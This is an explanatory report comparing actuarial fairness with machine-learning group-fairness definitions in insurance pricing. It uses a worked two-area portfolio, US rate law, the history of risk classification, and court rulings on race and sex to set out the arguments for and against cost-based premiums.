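# Actuarial fairness and machine-learning definitions of fairness in insurance pricing

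## How insurers set prices and where the question of fairness arises

Actuarial fairness is the principle that the price of an insurance policy should match the expected cost of the buyer's claims. Insurers have long used this principle to defend their prices. Machine-learning researchers usually define fairness by comparing how a model treats different groups, such as people of different races or sexes. The fair price for the same customer can differ between the two definitions. Some U.S. regulators now want insurers to test their models' results by race as well as show that their prices follow costs.

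### From pooled losses to a premium

Suppose that each of 10,000 drivers has a 5% chance of an accident this year, and that each accident costs 3,000 dollars. A driver who bears the risk alone pays either nothing or 3,000 dollars. Across the whole group, the insurer expects 500 accidents, and if the accidents are independent, the actual number will be between about 455 and 545 in roughly 19 years out of 20. So if everyone pays in 150 dollars, the fund will come close to covering everyone's losses. Pooling reduces the uncertainty but, as Frees and Huang (2021) point out in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, it does not change the amount each person can expect to lose.

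Actuaries, the specialists who estimate these costs, call the 150 dollars the pure premium. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuarial candidates, compute it as the frequency of claims times their average size, here 0.05 × 3,000. The premium, which is the price the customer pays, has to cover more than that:

premium = claims + cost of handling claims + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

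Underwriting expenses are the costs of selling and running policies. Some of them, such as an agent's commission, grow with the premium itself, so an insurer cannot simply add them on at the end. Werner and Modlin therefore divide:

average premium = (claims and claim handling per policy + fixed expenses per policy) ÷ (1 − variable expense share − profit share)

Suppose an insurer expects a policy to require 150 dollars for claims and their handling and 10 dollars for fixed expenses. It also sets aside 15% of the premium for commissions and similar expenses and 5% for profit. The remaining 80% of the premium must cover the 160 dollars, so the premium is 160 ÷ 0.80, or 200 dollars. Most of the argument about fairness concerns the 150 dollars for claims and their handling.

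That figure is a forecast. Insurers start from past claims and adjust them for inflation, changes in the law and changes in the kind of customer they attract, because the aim is to pay for next year's accidents rather than recover last year's losses.

A single price for everyone could fund the pool, but insurers try to forecast costs for narrower classes of people. One household's claims record usually contains too little data for a reliable forecast, so insurers rely on the records of similar households. They judge similarity by rating factors, the pieces of information that set the price (US textbooks often call them rating variables). For car insurance, Werner and Modlin list the driver's age and gender, the car's model year and the accident history. A typical rating manual starts with a base rate for one kind of customer and applies a multiplier for each factor. Narrower classes group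 people who are more alike, but a class that is too narrow contains too few people for a reliable average.

Factors also overlap. If young drivers cluster in one part of a city, an actuary who studies area by itself will set a higher price for that area because its drivers are young, and then charge those drivers again for their age. Many actuaries avoid such distortions by estimating all the factors together in one statistical model, commonly a generalized linear model, so that each factor accounts only for what the others leave unexplained. If a factor is left out of the model, the factors correlated with it will still pick up part of its effect. Newer methods and larger data sets widen the choice of factors, though Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, cite studies in which insurers' pricing models had so far changed little.

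Insurers may also deliberately set a price that differs from the estimate. The *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators draft model laws, covers one such practice. Some insurers had begun to model how readily each kind of customer would leave after a price rise, and to adjust prices accordingly. Critics objected that two drivers with the same risk could then pay different amounts. These critics were using expected cost as the measure of a fair price, as most insurers do when they defend a rating factor.

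### Loss ratio, cross-subsidy and adverse selection

Three terms from the trade recur throughout the dispute.

A loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, so an insurer with $300 million in claims and $400 million in premiums has a loss ratio of 75%. Insurers use it to check whether their rates are adequate, both overall and for particular customer segments. A group with a higher loss ratio costs the insurer more in claims per dollar of premium.

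A cross-subsidy is a transfer that arises when some customers pay more than their expected cost and others pay less. If an insurer charges 180 dollars each to two drivers with expected costs of 130 and 230 dollars, the first driver pays 50 dollars toward the second driver's cost. Insurance ordinarily moves money from people who had no accident to people who did, and nobody knows beforehand who will have one. A cross-subsidy differs because the prices already determine its direction when customers sign.

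Adverse selection is the movement of higher-cost customers toward an insurer that charges them the same price as lower-cost customers, while the lower-cost customers leave for cheaper rivals. Werner and Modlin illustrate it with two invented insurers, each starting with 25,000 high-risk drivers, who cost 230 dollars each to insure, and 25,000 low-risk drivers, who cost 130. Refined Company charges each group its cost. Simple Company charges everyone 180 dollars and at first breaks even, because it gains 1.25 million dollars on the low-risk drivers and loses the same amount on the high-risk ones. Each year, one driver in ten shops around and picks the lower price. After the first year, Simple Company has 27,500 high-risk drivers and 22,500 low-risk ones, and it is 250,000 dollars short. It raises its price to 185 dollars, which drives away more low-risk drivers. By the fifth year it charges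 197.20 dollars, more than two thirds of its customers are high-risk, and it is still losing money.

The spiral is less neat in real markets, and Werner and Modlin acknowledge that its speed depends on how well customers know rival prices and how much they care about them. Insurers that move first can benefit from the same pressure. The first motorcycle insurers to charge young riders more could lower their prices for adults, and they took many profitable adult customers from their competitors.

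### What the law means by "unfairly discriminatory"

Every rating factor leads insurers to treat some people differently from others. Actuaries call this discrimination, without implying that it is wrong. Frees and Huang, who say they use the word in "an entirely neutral way", give the example of car insurers, which routinely charge the young more than the old but ignore hair color, presumably because brown-haired and red-haired drivers are equally risky. The NAIC once told the US Supreme Court that insurers use the word more to describe than to condemn. Shapo, an insurance lawyer and former regulator, reports this remark in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (2020), which argues for cost-based pricing.

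In almost all US states, rates for personal insurance must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. (In 2015, according to the NAIC, Illinois applied the rule only to workers' compensation and medical liability insurance.) The *Standards for rates* in the Colorado Revised Statutes are a typical version. Rates are excessive if they are likely to produce an unreasonably high profit in the long run, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the service. They are inadequate if they clearly cannot sustain the projected losses and expenses, or if their continued use would tend to create a monopoly. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if, within practical limits, differences in price do not "reflect equitably" the differences in customers' expected claims and expenses. The *Rate standards* in the North Carolina General Statutes contain much the same test.

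The wording goes back to the 1940s. In 1945 Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left insurance regulation to the states but provided that federal antitrust law would apply wherever a state had not regulated by 1948. The states hurried to pass rating laws, most based on model bills that contained the three-part standard. Shapo reads this history as a national decision in favor of cost-based prices, but *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda 2022) notes that the Act itself never defined unfair discrimination. Courts and model laws supplied a definition based on cost. For example, a 1951 Arkansas opinion that Chibanda cites condemned unfair distinctions between risks of "essentially the same hazard".

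Actuaries wrote the same idea into their own rules. Under the fourth principle of the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988), a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is a sound estimate of the expected costs of an individual risk transfer. The society withdrew the statement in December 2020 but reinstated it in May 2021 for use in US-regulated ratemaking, after what Insurance Journal (2021) described as continuing pressure from actuaries who represented regulators and consumer interests. Actuaries representing consumers therefore also wanted to keep the cost standard, which they can use to challenge insurers whose prices stray from costs.

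The standard does not settle whether insurers may use a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts different treatment. Chibanda notes that neither the 1945 Act nor the model legislation that followed it barred insurers from using race in setting rates. The cost test alone would allow them to use it wherever costs differed. The prohibitions come from state laws, which vary. In car insurance, some states forbid any use of race in rating, while others restrict it only in decisions such as renewal or cancellation.

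Prohibiting insurers from using a characteristic does not necessarily remove price differences between groups. US insurers generally do not collect their customers' race, religion or national origin, so any difference in price between such groups must result from other information. Chibanda repeats an example from the American Academy of Actuaries in which a minority group is younger on average than the population. If young drivers pay more, the group will pay more on average, although nobody asked about race. The traditional standard allows this as long as age predicts claims. Colorado adopted a broader definition in 2021, which also considers the outcomes for protected groups when an insurer uses certain outside data about consumers. In *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Leong, Moncher and Jordan (2024) compare the old and new definitions for their fellow actuaries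 and conclude that fairness is not purely mathematical and "is for society to decide".

The kind of insurance also matters. Frees and Huang observe that people judge a product differently once it is compulsory or nearly so, because it then looks less like an ordinary purchase and more like a social good. Car insurance, which most drivers must have by law, is therefore a natural setting for debates about fairness.

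### A portfolio of a thousand drivers

Y stands for a driver's claims over the coming year, in dollars, X for the rating factors, and D for the protected attribute. E[Y | X] means the expected, or average, claims of people with the same X, and E[Y | X, D] means the average for people with the same X and D. The rest of this report leaves out expenses and profit, so a premium is actuarially fair if it equals expected claims.

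Barry and Charpentier use this kind of notation to show what classification does. Let Θ (theta) stand for everything that would fix a driver's true level of risk. Then the total variation in claims splits in two:

Var[Y] = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

The first term on the right is luck, which remains even among people with identical risks, and the insurer bears it. The second is the spread between people's expected costs, and policyholders bear it if each pays a price matched to Θ. Insurers observe X, not Θ, and each factor they add to X that helps predict claims moves some variation from the common pool into individual premiums.

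A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 drivers, 500 in group a and 500 in group b, spread across two areas. Group is the protected attribute D, and area is the only rating factor X.

| Group | Area | Drivers | Expected yearly claims per driver | Expected total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 1 | 400 | 400 | 160,000 |
| a | 2 | 100 | 600 | 60,000 |
| b | 1 | 100 | 600 | 60,000 |
| b | 2 | 400 | 800 | 320,000 |

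Group a costs 220,000 dollars in all, or 440 per driver. Group b costs 380,000, or 760 per driver. The insurer needs 600,000 dollars to break even, an average of 600 from each driver.

The 320-dollar gap between the groups has two parts. Within either area, a driver from group b costs 200 dollars more than a driver from group a. The remaining 120 dollars come from where people live. Area 2 adds 200 dollars to anyone's expected claims, and 80% of group b live there against 20% of group a, a difference of 60 percentage points. Area thus predicts claims independently of group, but it also predicts group, since guessing that a driver in area 2 belongs to group b is right four times out of five.

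The example assumes a 200-dollar difference between the groups within an area without explaining it, and the letters don't represent actual populations. In a real portfolio, such a gap might reflect longer commutes, worse roads, a greater readiness to file claims, or some other cause the insurer never recorded. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits of the 1980s over sex-based car premiums argued that women's claims cost less because women drove fewer miles, so mileage was the real factor and sex a poor proxy for it. The example also assumes that the insurer knows the four expected costs exactly, which no real insurer does.

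What, then, is a fair price here? There are four main answers.

1. Charge each driver the expected cost that all the available information supports, including group where group helps to predict claims.
2. Charge expected cost, but leave out certain factors, however accurate, because people should not have to pay more on account of them.
3. Compare the results for a and b, and accept the prices only if the two groups come out equal on some chosen measure, such as the average premium.
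4. Let area count for the difference that area itself makes to claims, and remove whatever it adds by giving away a driver's group.

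## The case for charging each person their expected cost

Most insurers would defend charging each driver their expected cost, estimated from all the available information. In the portfolio, a driver from group a in area 1 would pay 400 dollars, a driver from group b in area 2 would pay 800, and everyone else would pay 600.

### From fair bets to fair premiums

Heras, Pradier and Teira, in *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, trace the "fair" in "actuarially fair" to a theory of just exchange much older than insurance companies. Aristotle held that two people with equal claims to a good but unequal shares of it should each end up with the average of the two shares. In the sixteenth century, the Dominican theologian Domingo de Soto extended the idea to ventures with uncertain outcomes, arguing that partners should divide the proceeds in proportion to the risks they took. This let him distinguish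 insurance from usury, since an insurer earns the premium by taking on someone else's risk, while a lender collects interest without bearing any.

In 1657 the mathematician Christiaan Huygens turned the principle into a formula. Suppose an interrupted game would have paid s or t, with equal chances, and two newcomers want to buy the players' seats. Huygens imagined that they each stake x in a new game and agree that the winner takes the pot of 2x but gives s to the loser. The winner keeps 2x − s, so the new game matches the old one if 2x − s = t. The fair price of a seat is therefore x = (s + t)/2, now called the expected value. Huygens derived it from the equal positions of the two players, without measuring a probability.

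Nobody could deduce the chance of a death or a shipwreck from that kind of symmetry, and two accounts of a fair price developed. The French jurist Jean Domat held that any price agreed for a bargain about an uncertain event was fair if both sides were equally uncertain about the event and neither hid information. The astronomer Edmund Halley instead used records of deaths in the city of Breslau to calculate, in 1693, that the odds against dying within a year were 100 to 1 at age 20 and 38 to 1 at age 50. He argued that the price of insuring a life should follow such odds. An outsider can check a price set this way. By 1810, according to Phenomenal World (2020), English law allowed a party to undo the sale of a reversion (a right to property that takes effect later, often on someone's death) solely because the price departed from the fair one.

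The two accounts came into conflict over a widows' pension fund in Hanover, which had signed up more than 5,000 couples and used a mortality table to set their contributions. In the early 1780s many subscribers refused to pay because they thought the fund had miscalculated and so cheated them. The Leipzig lawyers who judged the case agreed with Domat that the length of a life was completely uncertain, with or without a table. Halley's method also gave conflicting answers depending on the table used. Across the historical tables that Heras and colleagues compare, the life expectancy of a six-year-old ranged from 19 to 48 years, and the most expensive annuity on such a child cost about 80% more than the cheapest.

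The idea of a single correct price became believable again in the nineteenth century, as insurers converged on shared tables. By the 1880s British life insurers had adopted tables from the actuaries' own professional bodies. The tables described certain kinds of healthy white men, and insurers charged everyone else extra. Heras and colleagues conjecture that fairness had by then become a selling point, because it promised healthy customers a lower price. Actuaries draw a different lesson from the period, and still cite the collapse of the assessment societies, which sold life insurance at rates that ignored age.

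In *Better Together?*, Donahue and Barocas (2021) credit the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1963 work with the modern definition of actuarial fairness, in which each member of the pool pays their own expected costs. American actuaries use a similar definition. Their profession's rules for sorting customers into classes, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), define rates as "equitable" or "fair" if the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost. The board explained that it meant both words in a very limited sense that applies only to rates. Under the rules, actuaries should choose factors that correlate with cost, but they need not show that a factor causes it.

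In a January 2024 draft revision, the Actuarial Standards Board proposed removing the sentence about equitable and fair rates and telling actuaries to consider the potential for unintended bias. The draft also removes "inequity" from the 2005 appendix's warning that ignoring differences in risk leads to "financial distress and inequity". A task force was still working on the revision in 2025, according to the board's *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026). If the board adopts the draft as it stands, the standard's main justification for cost-based classes will be that they keep insurance viable.

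### The arguments for cost-based prices

A conference handout from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2012) lists three purposes of risk classification: to keep the insurance system financially sound, to be fair, and to let economic incentives operate. It describes them as compatible, and they may well be, but they don't all support the same prices, as the portfolio shows. Suppose the insurer can charge a flat price, a price for each area, or a price for each combination of area and group. The 500 drivers in area 1 cost $220,000 in total, or $440 each, and the 500 in area 2 cost $380,000, or $760 each.

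| Group and area | Drivers | Expected claims | Flat price | Area price | Price by area and group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a, area 1 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 440 | 400 |
| a, area 2 | 100 | 600 | 600 | 760 | 600 |
| b, area 1 | 100 | 600 | 600 | 440 | 600 |
| b, area 2 | 400 | 800 | 600 | 760 | 800 |

**Equal treatment.** Clifford and Iuculano, who defend HIV testing by insurers, hold that "policyholders with the same expected risk of loss should be treated equally" (quoted in Daniels 1990, *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*). One attraction of this rule is that it forbids an insurer to charge one of two equally risky drivers more because that driver is less likely to shop around.

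But a flat price also obeys this rule, since it charges everyone the same. The area price breaks it, because a driver from group a in area 2 and a driver from group b in area 1 each cost 600 dollars, yet one is charged 760 and the other 440. So the rule alone does not justify moving from a flat price to a cost-based one, and a tariff that moves only part of the way can break it. The insurer also needs the premise that people with different risks should pay different amounts. Clifford and Iuculano supply such a premise when they write that insurers have a responsibility to match each premium to the individual's risk.

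The usual reason for that premise is that low-cost customers should not have to pay for other people's risks. Under the flat price, each of the 400 group a drivers in area 1 pays 200 dollars toward the costs of the group b drivers in area 2, for a total of 80,000 dollars. The drivers who pay this can reasonably object that they bought insurance to protect themselves against accidents and that the transfer gives them no extra protection.

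Daniels replies that the objection rests on the strong assumption that people are entitled to profit from any of their traits, including a low risk of disease. A libertarian such as Robert Nozick might accept this assumption, but John Rawls would not, because in his theory people must choose principles of justice without knowing which traits they have. American law already rejects the assumption in its most general form by forbidding employers to treat race or sex as an economic asset. Daniels concludes that actuarial accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair insurance scheme. Medical insurance is the hardest case for insurers because sick people have an unusually strong claim to care. The reply has less force for insurance on an expensive car, but it still shows that "you are cheaper to insure" and "you deserve to pay less" are separate claims.

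Heath (2007), in *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting*, is more sympathetic to insurers but thinks the two main defences of risk classification justify too much, because they would give insurers more freedom to choose customers and terms than most other businesses have. Heath defends a limited right to price by risk, with exceptions where other important social goods are at stake.

Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, makes a newer argument based on equality. It compares how much each customer gains from insurance, meaning the most they would pay for it minus the price. Suppose every driver would pay up to 60% more than their expected cost. At a flat price of 600 dollars, a driver with an expected cost of 400 would have paid up to 640 and gains 40, while a driver with an expected cost of 800 would have paid up to 1,280 and gains 680. If each pays their expected cost, they gain 240 and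 480. Cost-based prices therefore make the gains more equal, although the drivers no longer pay the same price.

This ingenious argument turns the usual egalitarian complaint into a defense of charging expected cost. However, it supports charging exactly the expected cost only if everyone would be willing to pay the same dollar amount above their own expected cost. In the example, equal gains of $360 would require prices of $280 and $920, so the insurer would have to charge the riskier driver more than their expected cost. The argument also depends on a dollar of gain being equally valuable to everyone, which is doubtful if one of the drivers is poor.

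**Adverse selection.** Insurers also have a more practical reason to base prices on cost: customers charged more than their expected cost may leave. How much classification this justifies depends on how much people dislike risk. Suppose insurance is voluntary and drivers will pay up to 30% above their expected cost. If the price is 600 dollars, the 400 cheapest drivers go uninsured, because they will pay at most 520. The remaining 600 cost about 733 dollars on average. They all stay at that price, so the pool shrinks but does not collapse.

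Every driver still buys insurance at the area price. The driver who gets the worst deal, from group a in area 2, is charged 760 dollars and would pay up to 780. A rival that also priced by group could still win that driver with an offer of 600, so a single insurer may feel it has to price by group too. But this pressure comes from the rival's finer classes, and a rule that barred every insurer from using them would remove it. Donahue and Barocas also note that adverse selection has been a less serious threat in practice than the theory suggests.

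The reinsurer Gen Re argues that flat prices work where everyone participates and nobody can influence the benefit, roughly as in US Social Security Disability Insurance. People choose whether to buy individual life insurance and how much, so someone who expects to die soon can take out a large policy. This is a good reason to let life insurers ask about health, but a weaker reason for fine price distinctions in compulsory car insurance, although drivers can still choose how much optional cover to add.

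**Incentives.** If reckless drivers pay no more than careful ones, they have less reason to slow down, and the whole pool bears the cost. Economists call this moral hazard. This is the only argument for cost-based prices that depends on people controlling their risk, so it doesn't support surcharges based on age, which people can't change. Changing the factor must also reduce claims. Suppose drivers in area 2 have more accidents. If the cause is dangerous junctions, a driver who moves away becomes safer. But if the cause is long commutes, a driver who moves and keeps the same commute gets the discount without becoming safer.

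The 2005 standard lets actuaries use either kind of factor, because it does not require them to prove that a factor causes losses. Donahue and Barocas point out more generally that actuarial fairness does not depend on whether people are responsible for their risk. So an insurer who defends a tariff by appealing to personal responsibility is usually defending only some of the tariff's factors.

### How fine should the classes be?

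All three tariffs in the table are accurate in the sense that the premium for each class equals that class's average claims. Drivers who pay the flat 600 dollars cost 600 on average. Under the area tariff, those who pay 440 cost 440 on average, and those who pay 760 cost 760.

This is no accident of the numbers. Let C be the class in which the insurer places a driver, and let the price be that class's average claims, P = E[Y | C]. Then

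E[Y | P] = P

whatever the classes are. Even a tariff based on hair color would pass, provided the insurer knew the average for each color. (Calibration within groups is stricter, since it requires the match to hold separately for a and b.) An insurer who says that prices match average claims has therefore not yet explained why these are the right classes.

One natural answer is that prices should also come as close as possible to each driver's expected cost. The average squared gap between price and expected claims is 32,000 for the flat price, 6,400 for the area price and zero for the price by area and group. By the variance formula from the previous section, area alone captures 80% of the variance in drivers' expected costs. Barry and Charpentier describe how actuaries gradually came to imagine a "perfect rate", with only identical risks in each class, and began to see finer classes as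 progress towards the truth as well as a defence against competitors.

But a driver's expected cost depends on what the insurer knows. Suppose half of the 800-dollar drivers have long commutes and cost 1,000 dollars, while the other half cost 600. Under the 800-dollar price, which had looked fair, each driver in the second half pays a 200-dollar subsidy to the first. If the insurer learned about the drivers' brakes, their expected costs could change again. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Heras and colleagues attribute the conflicting mortality tables of the eighteenth century to it. More data can establish the average cost of drivers with long commutes, but not whether insurers should use commuting to set prices.

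No one can directly check a single driver's expected cost, because each driver lives through the year only once and either has an accident or doesn't. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) therefore treats actuarial fairness for individuals as untestable and describes comparing reference classes as a weaker version of it.

A perfectly accurate rate would also abolish insurance, because an insurer who knew everything that determines next year's accidents would charge each driver the cost of their own. Barry and Charpentier reply that some uncertainty will always remain, and for car accidents they are surely right. But the amount of uncertainty depends on the available data, so it is an odd basis for a fixed moral line between bad luck, which the pool should share, and high risk, for which the individual should pay.

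Actuaries reply more modestly that very small classes give unreliable estimates. Suppose each accident costs 3,000 dollars and nobody has more than one a year. A driver with expected claims of 600 dollars a year then has a one-in-five chance of an accident. In a class of 100 such drivers, average claims will fall between about 360 and 840 dollars in roughly 19 years out of 20. That range is wider than the 200-dollar differences the insurer wants to detect. The Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to balance the similarity of a class's members against the amount of data the class provides, to consider the cost of sorting people, and to use professional judgment.

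This is sensible advice about estimation but a strange definition of fairness. An insurer with a million drivers has enough data to use finer classes than one with a thousand, so the same person's fair price would depend on how many other customers the company has.

In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) give each type of customer a benchmark price based on risk and treat the grouping of customers as a separate, explicit choice. They measure how far prices move from the benchmarks when an insurer puts customers with different benchmarks in one class. In the portfolio, three classes priced at 400, 600 and 800 dollars would lose no accuracy, because the two 600-dollar groups can share a class. Any coarser grouping would make prices less accurate, and the insurer can weigh that loss against other aims. Someone must still decide how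 much detail goes into the benchmark.

### What telematics and machine learning change

Telematics devices record a car's position, speed and acceleration almost continuously. Machine-learning programs can search this data for useful predictors that an actuary would not have thought to try. Together they make much finer classes possible, though in 2022 Barry and Charpentier thought the change had affected how people think about insurance more than what insurers do.

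At its best, this technology could greatly strengthen the case for cost-based prices. If the 200-dollar gap between groups a and b within each area came entirely from the distance people drive, an insurer with mileage data could charge the same 400, 600 and 800 dollars without asking about group, and drivers could lower their premiums by driving less. The arguments from equal treatment and from incentives would then support the same tariff. Barry and Charpentier quote the reinsurer Munich Re making a similar case after Europe's top court barred insurers from pricing by sex. Munich Re argued that telematics lets an insurer see how someone drives and reward the better drivers, whatever their sex.

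But more detailed data does not always reflect people's choices. Insurers that use a device to record night driving will charge more to nurses on night shifts as well as to people coming home from parties. Barry and Charpentier also cite researchers who predicted how often people have car accidents from satellite images of their homes. Such a correlation could satisfy the 2005 standard, but drivers could not use it to lower their risk. The Actuarial Standards Board's draft revision is somewhat stricter. It would require a rational explanation that the link between a factor and the risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but it still would not require proof that the factor causes the risk.

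Finer classes also reduce pooling. Abraham (1985), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification*, observed that attitudes to insurance are divided between assessing risks and sharing them. Insurers could do a fair amount of both with broad classes, but Barry and Charpentier warn that individual prices may leave the people whom a model rates as riskiest unable to afford cover. Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, reports the industry's position that premiums should match expected losses as closely as possible. On that view, every gain in accuracy is a gain in fairness. Landes argues that the principle must also be judged as a way of dividing the gains and burdens of cooperation, and better predictions do not help with that judgement.

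*A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras, Pradier and Teira, 2024) revives Domat's idea and defines the fair price as the one the parties agree on when both are equally uncertain about the insured event. An insurer with a detailed driving record and a model that the customer cannot inspect may know more about the customer's chances than the customer does, so a more accurate price could be less fair by this definition. Insurers can answer that drivers have always known things about their own habits that no questionnaire revealed, and that sensors only remove this advantage. This answer is more convincing when drivers can see their own data and how it affects the price.

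## The case for barring some accurate risk factors

People who think insurers should not use some accurate risk factors usually argue in one of two ways. The civil-rights argument is that nobody should pay more because of their race, sex or similar group membership, even if their group costs more on average. The solidarity argument is that a community should share certain risks, such as illness, regardless of who faces them or why. Under the civil-rights argument, the insurer in the portfolio could not price by group and would charge the area prices of 440 and 760 dollars. A supporter of solidarity might also drop area and charge everyone 600 dollars.

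### What critics object to in a rating factor

Barry and Charpentier sort the historical disputes by what critics thought was wrong with the factor. Some factors do not reflect risk, because the insurer made a mistake or relied on a stereotype. Underwriting manuals of the 1970s, for example, described women as unreliable workers who could not make financial decisions. Other factors correlate with claims but do not cause them. Their example is redlining, the refusal to do business in mostly Black neighborhoods, where address served as a stand-in for race. Sometimes people accept that a factor both predicts and causes claims but still don't want insurers to use it, as with genetic data in health insurance.

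An insurer who believes in cost-based prices can agree with the complaint about stereotypes, because a factor that doesn't predict cost doesn't belong in those prices. Accepting the other complaints would mean giving up some accuracy. Those complaints are also hard to tell apart, because people disagree about causes. Life insurers did not build smoking into their mortality tables until the 1980s, partly because its link to mortality remained controversial. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in 1958 that a genetic trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If he had been right, smoking would have been only a correlate of lung cancer, and the cause would have been a trait that smokers could not control.

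Many people think it matters whether customers can control a risk factor. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which follows from a person's choices, from brute luck, which doesn't. Regulators could let insurers charge only for differences in risk that come from option luck. But it is often unclear what counts as a choice. Some people live on a flood plain for the view, and others because they can't afford to live anywhere else.

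Frees and Huang treat control over a risk factor as one consideration among several. Nobody controls their age, yet people may tolerate pricing by age because everyone who lives long enough pays less at some ages and more at others. Some US laws forbid insurers to use a history of intimate partner violence, because victims who feared a higher premium might avoid doctors or the police. That is a good reason for a ban even if the factor predicts claims well.

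### Race and life insurance

In 1881 Prudential, an American company that sold small life insurance policies to working-class families, began paying Black policyholders' families a third less than white families for the same premium. Massachusetts responded in 1884 with a law against "any distinction or discrimination between white persons and colored persons" in life insurance premiums. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey passed similar laws over the next ten years.

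Frederick Hoffman, a statistician supported by Prudential, answered in 1896 with a book of figures showing that Black Americans died younger. According to Barry and Charpentier, Hoffman argued that insuring them at the same rate as whites would be statistically inequitable, so an insurer could comply with the law only by not insuring them. In practice this made Black Americans uninsurable. The states had regulated the price but had not required insurers to sell at that price. Any ban that holds a group's premium below its expected cost gives insurers the same reason to turn the group away.

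The difference in mortality was real, but Hoffman took it as proof that something innate in Black people made them die sooner. Critics, including W. E. B. Du Bois, attributed it to the conditions in which Black people lived. The critics were surely right, so race is one of the factors that predict mortality without causing it.

Resting the whole case on that would be awkward, though, because an insurer could have dropped race and charged for bad housing and dangerous work instead. Those do cause early deaths, and Black families would still have paid more, largely because of earlier discrimination. Barry and Charpentier cite Jonathan Simon, who argued in 1988 that neither correlation nor causation ultimately matters when the aim is to fight blatant social discrimination. In Simon's view, pricing by such a factor makes the difference in treatment look natural and so helps preserve it. This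 argument does not depend on medical research, but it sets no obvious limit on which factors to bar, since many ordinary rating factors reflect past injustice to some degree.

### Two court rulings on sex

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension plan and deducted 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual in pay because of sex.

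Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that the generalization about women was true. But the statute protects individuals, and many women die sooner than the average man. Those women took home less pay throughout their careers and never collected the extra years of pension meant to make up for it. The department replied that it was charging for longevity rather than sex. Stevens pointed out that many things affect longevity and that the department had considered only sex. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on this question, arguing that sex was the only objective feature on which an employer could reliably base the difference in cost.

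Stevens's point about individuals is true of every rating factor. Most young drivers have no accident in a given year, yet they still pay the young driver's price. So the mismatch between average and individual can't by itself explain why sex is barred but age and car model are allowed. Congress singled out sex by naming it in the statute. In Barry and Charpentier's terms, the court in *Manhart* accepted the prediction, but the law forbade its use.

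The ruling was limited to employers, and Stevens noted that an employer could still set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy whatever pension the open market offered. The Court went further in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), holding that an employer could not offer a plan that paid women less per month for the same contributions. Neither case stopped insurers from using sex to price policies they sold directly to the public.

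A 2004 EU directive told member states to end differences in insurance premiums and benefits based on sex, but it let them exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged it. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption, with effect from December 21, 2012.

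The Court reasoned that the directive's aim was equal premiums and that men and women were comparable for insurance purposes under its terms. An exemption with no end date would let member states put off that aim forever, which conflicted with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The ruling therefore depended heavily on what EU lawmakers had already committed to. The Court did not find that the statistics were wrong or that sex was irrelevant to risk.

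The broader moral argument came from Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court. Kokott wrote that sex, like race and ethnic origin, is inseparable from the insured person and beyond that person's influence. (Barry and Charpentier attribute this line to the judge.) Kokott also thought that habits and circumstances explained much of the difference in risk, and that insurers used sex because it was easy to record. The second objection would fail if women's longer lives turned out to have a purely biological cause, but the first would still apply because people don't choose their sex.

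### Sharing the cost of illness

Before insurance, as Frees and Huang describe it, a person could prepare for a loss only by being prudent. Supporters of solidarity start from the idea that a pool makes the loss everyone's responsibility, and that its members accept this because they expect the same treatment in return. How far this sharing goes depends on who runs the pool. A shareholder-owned company can treat each policy as a separate bargain and charge each customer for their own risk, while governments regularly use insurance to move money toward people who are worse off.

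The case for barring a risk factor also depends on what the insurance pays for. In many countries people regard health insurance as a social good that should give everyone access to a certain level of care. They more often see life insurance as an ordinary purchase. Frees and Huang place disability and long-term care insurance somewhere between the two. If health insurers charged each person their expected cost, people who need the most treatment would face the highest premiums, often when illness had reduced their earnings.

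Healthy people have a selfish reason to agree to share these costs. A one-year policy priced at expected cost pays for an illness that starts this year, but not for the higher premiums the patient will face every year afterward. A rule that keeps sick people's premiums down insures the healthy against those increases, so part of the apparent subsidy is cover they may need themselves. This argument is weaker for someone born with a serious condition, who never had a healthy period in which to buy such cover, so the case for sharing that person's costs has to rest on need.

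Community rating puts the idea into practice. Under pure community rating, an insurer charges everyone in an area the same price for the same plan, whatever their health. The early Blue Cross plans of the 1930s did this voluntarily, until commercial insurers began to win over healthier groups by basing each group's price on its own claims. The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, made a modified version compulsory for individual and small-group plans from 2014. Insurers must accept every applicant, and they may vary the price only by age, tobacco use, area and family size. They can charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users at most one and a half times as much as others. The pool therefore shares the full cost of illness and part of the cost of age, but insurers can charge more for tobacco use, which people can give up, though with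 difficulty.

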